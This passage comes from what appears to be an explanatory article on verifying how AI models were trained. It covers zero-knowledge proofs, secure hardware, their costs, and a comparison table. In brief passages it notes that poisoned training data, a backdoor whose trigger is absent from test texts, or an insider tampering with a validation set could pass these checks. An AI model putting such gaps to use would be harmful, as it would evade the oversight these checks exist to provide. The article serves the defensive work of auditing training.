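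The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review systems for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 14 to 29 days. Checking a finished proof usually takes seconds or less.

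Proving a training run takes longer when the run updates all of the model's weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is a long series of steps, often randomised, that each depend on the last. Kaizen, a system for proving full training, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image classifier by current standards. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

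*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving every training step by basing its proof on how close the finished model is to the best solution. This could suit a simple model like the spam filter, whose penalised loss has a single lowest point. The proof would fail if the learning rate were so low that training stopped early, too far from that point, and the order of the batches wouldn't matter. Large neural networks have no such single point to compare with.

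*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a trained model's test score rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, then proves what score those weights achieve on them. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training had lasted. An auditor could use this method to measure the gap in scores between two groups without seeing the model. But like any other test, it would miss a backdoor unless one of the texts contained the trigger.

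For the largest models, proofs of training exist only as a plan. One earlier estimate put the overhead at about 500,000 times the training itself, which would turn a one-day run into nearly 1,400 years. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes reducing this by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. The trainer would commit to the data, starting weights and model design in advance, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network would independently record the traffic between machines.

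They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs, mostly from making the calculations exactly repeatable, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or activating only some parts of a model for each word, both of which are common in leading models.

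### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement identifying the code they loaded. If an insider had replaced part of the training software, the code identified in the statement would not match the approved version. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the design of the isolated area. A flaw in either could let someone produce a valid statement for a tampered run.

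A company checking its own staff may reasonably trust the chip manufacturer. That is harder for rival countries checking each other's training runs, because only a handful of firms make the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification are six to ten years away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore tentatively favors repeating random samples of the work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they improve enough.

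| Method | What it can establish | Extra cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | The files haven't changed since someone signed them | Very low | The signer |
| Training Witnesses | Randomly checked updates followed the declared rule | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory at 2 billion parameters | The attesting program |
| Secure hardware | Approved code ran on the chip | Low | The manufacturer and the chip's design |
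| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | Every update followed the declared rule | About 1,000 times the step itself in low-rank fine-tuning | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model achieved a stated score | About 40 to 130 seconds for the main calculations | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose the e-mail provider had a flawless proof that its spam filter came from the declared data and settings. The proof would still hold if the declared data contained poisoned messages, because the training program did use them. It would also hold if the engineer who wrote the approved configuration file had set a penalty too low. The proof would rule out a secret change to that file, but it wouldn't show whether the original number was a good choice.

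Model selection needs its own check, because an insider who tampers with the validation set can change which of several honestly trained candidates is selected. The provider would also have to prove how it compared the candidates on a validation set it had hashed beforehand. Decision thresholds and other rules added after training need their own checks too.

A proof would still make an investigation easier. If the filter started blocking minority-language mail, the provider could rule out hidden edits during training and focus on the declared messages, labels and settings. It would have these on file, along with the names of the people who approved them.
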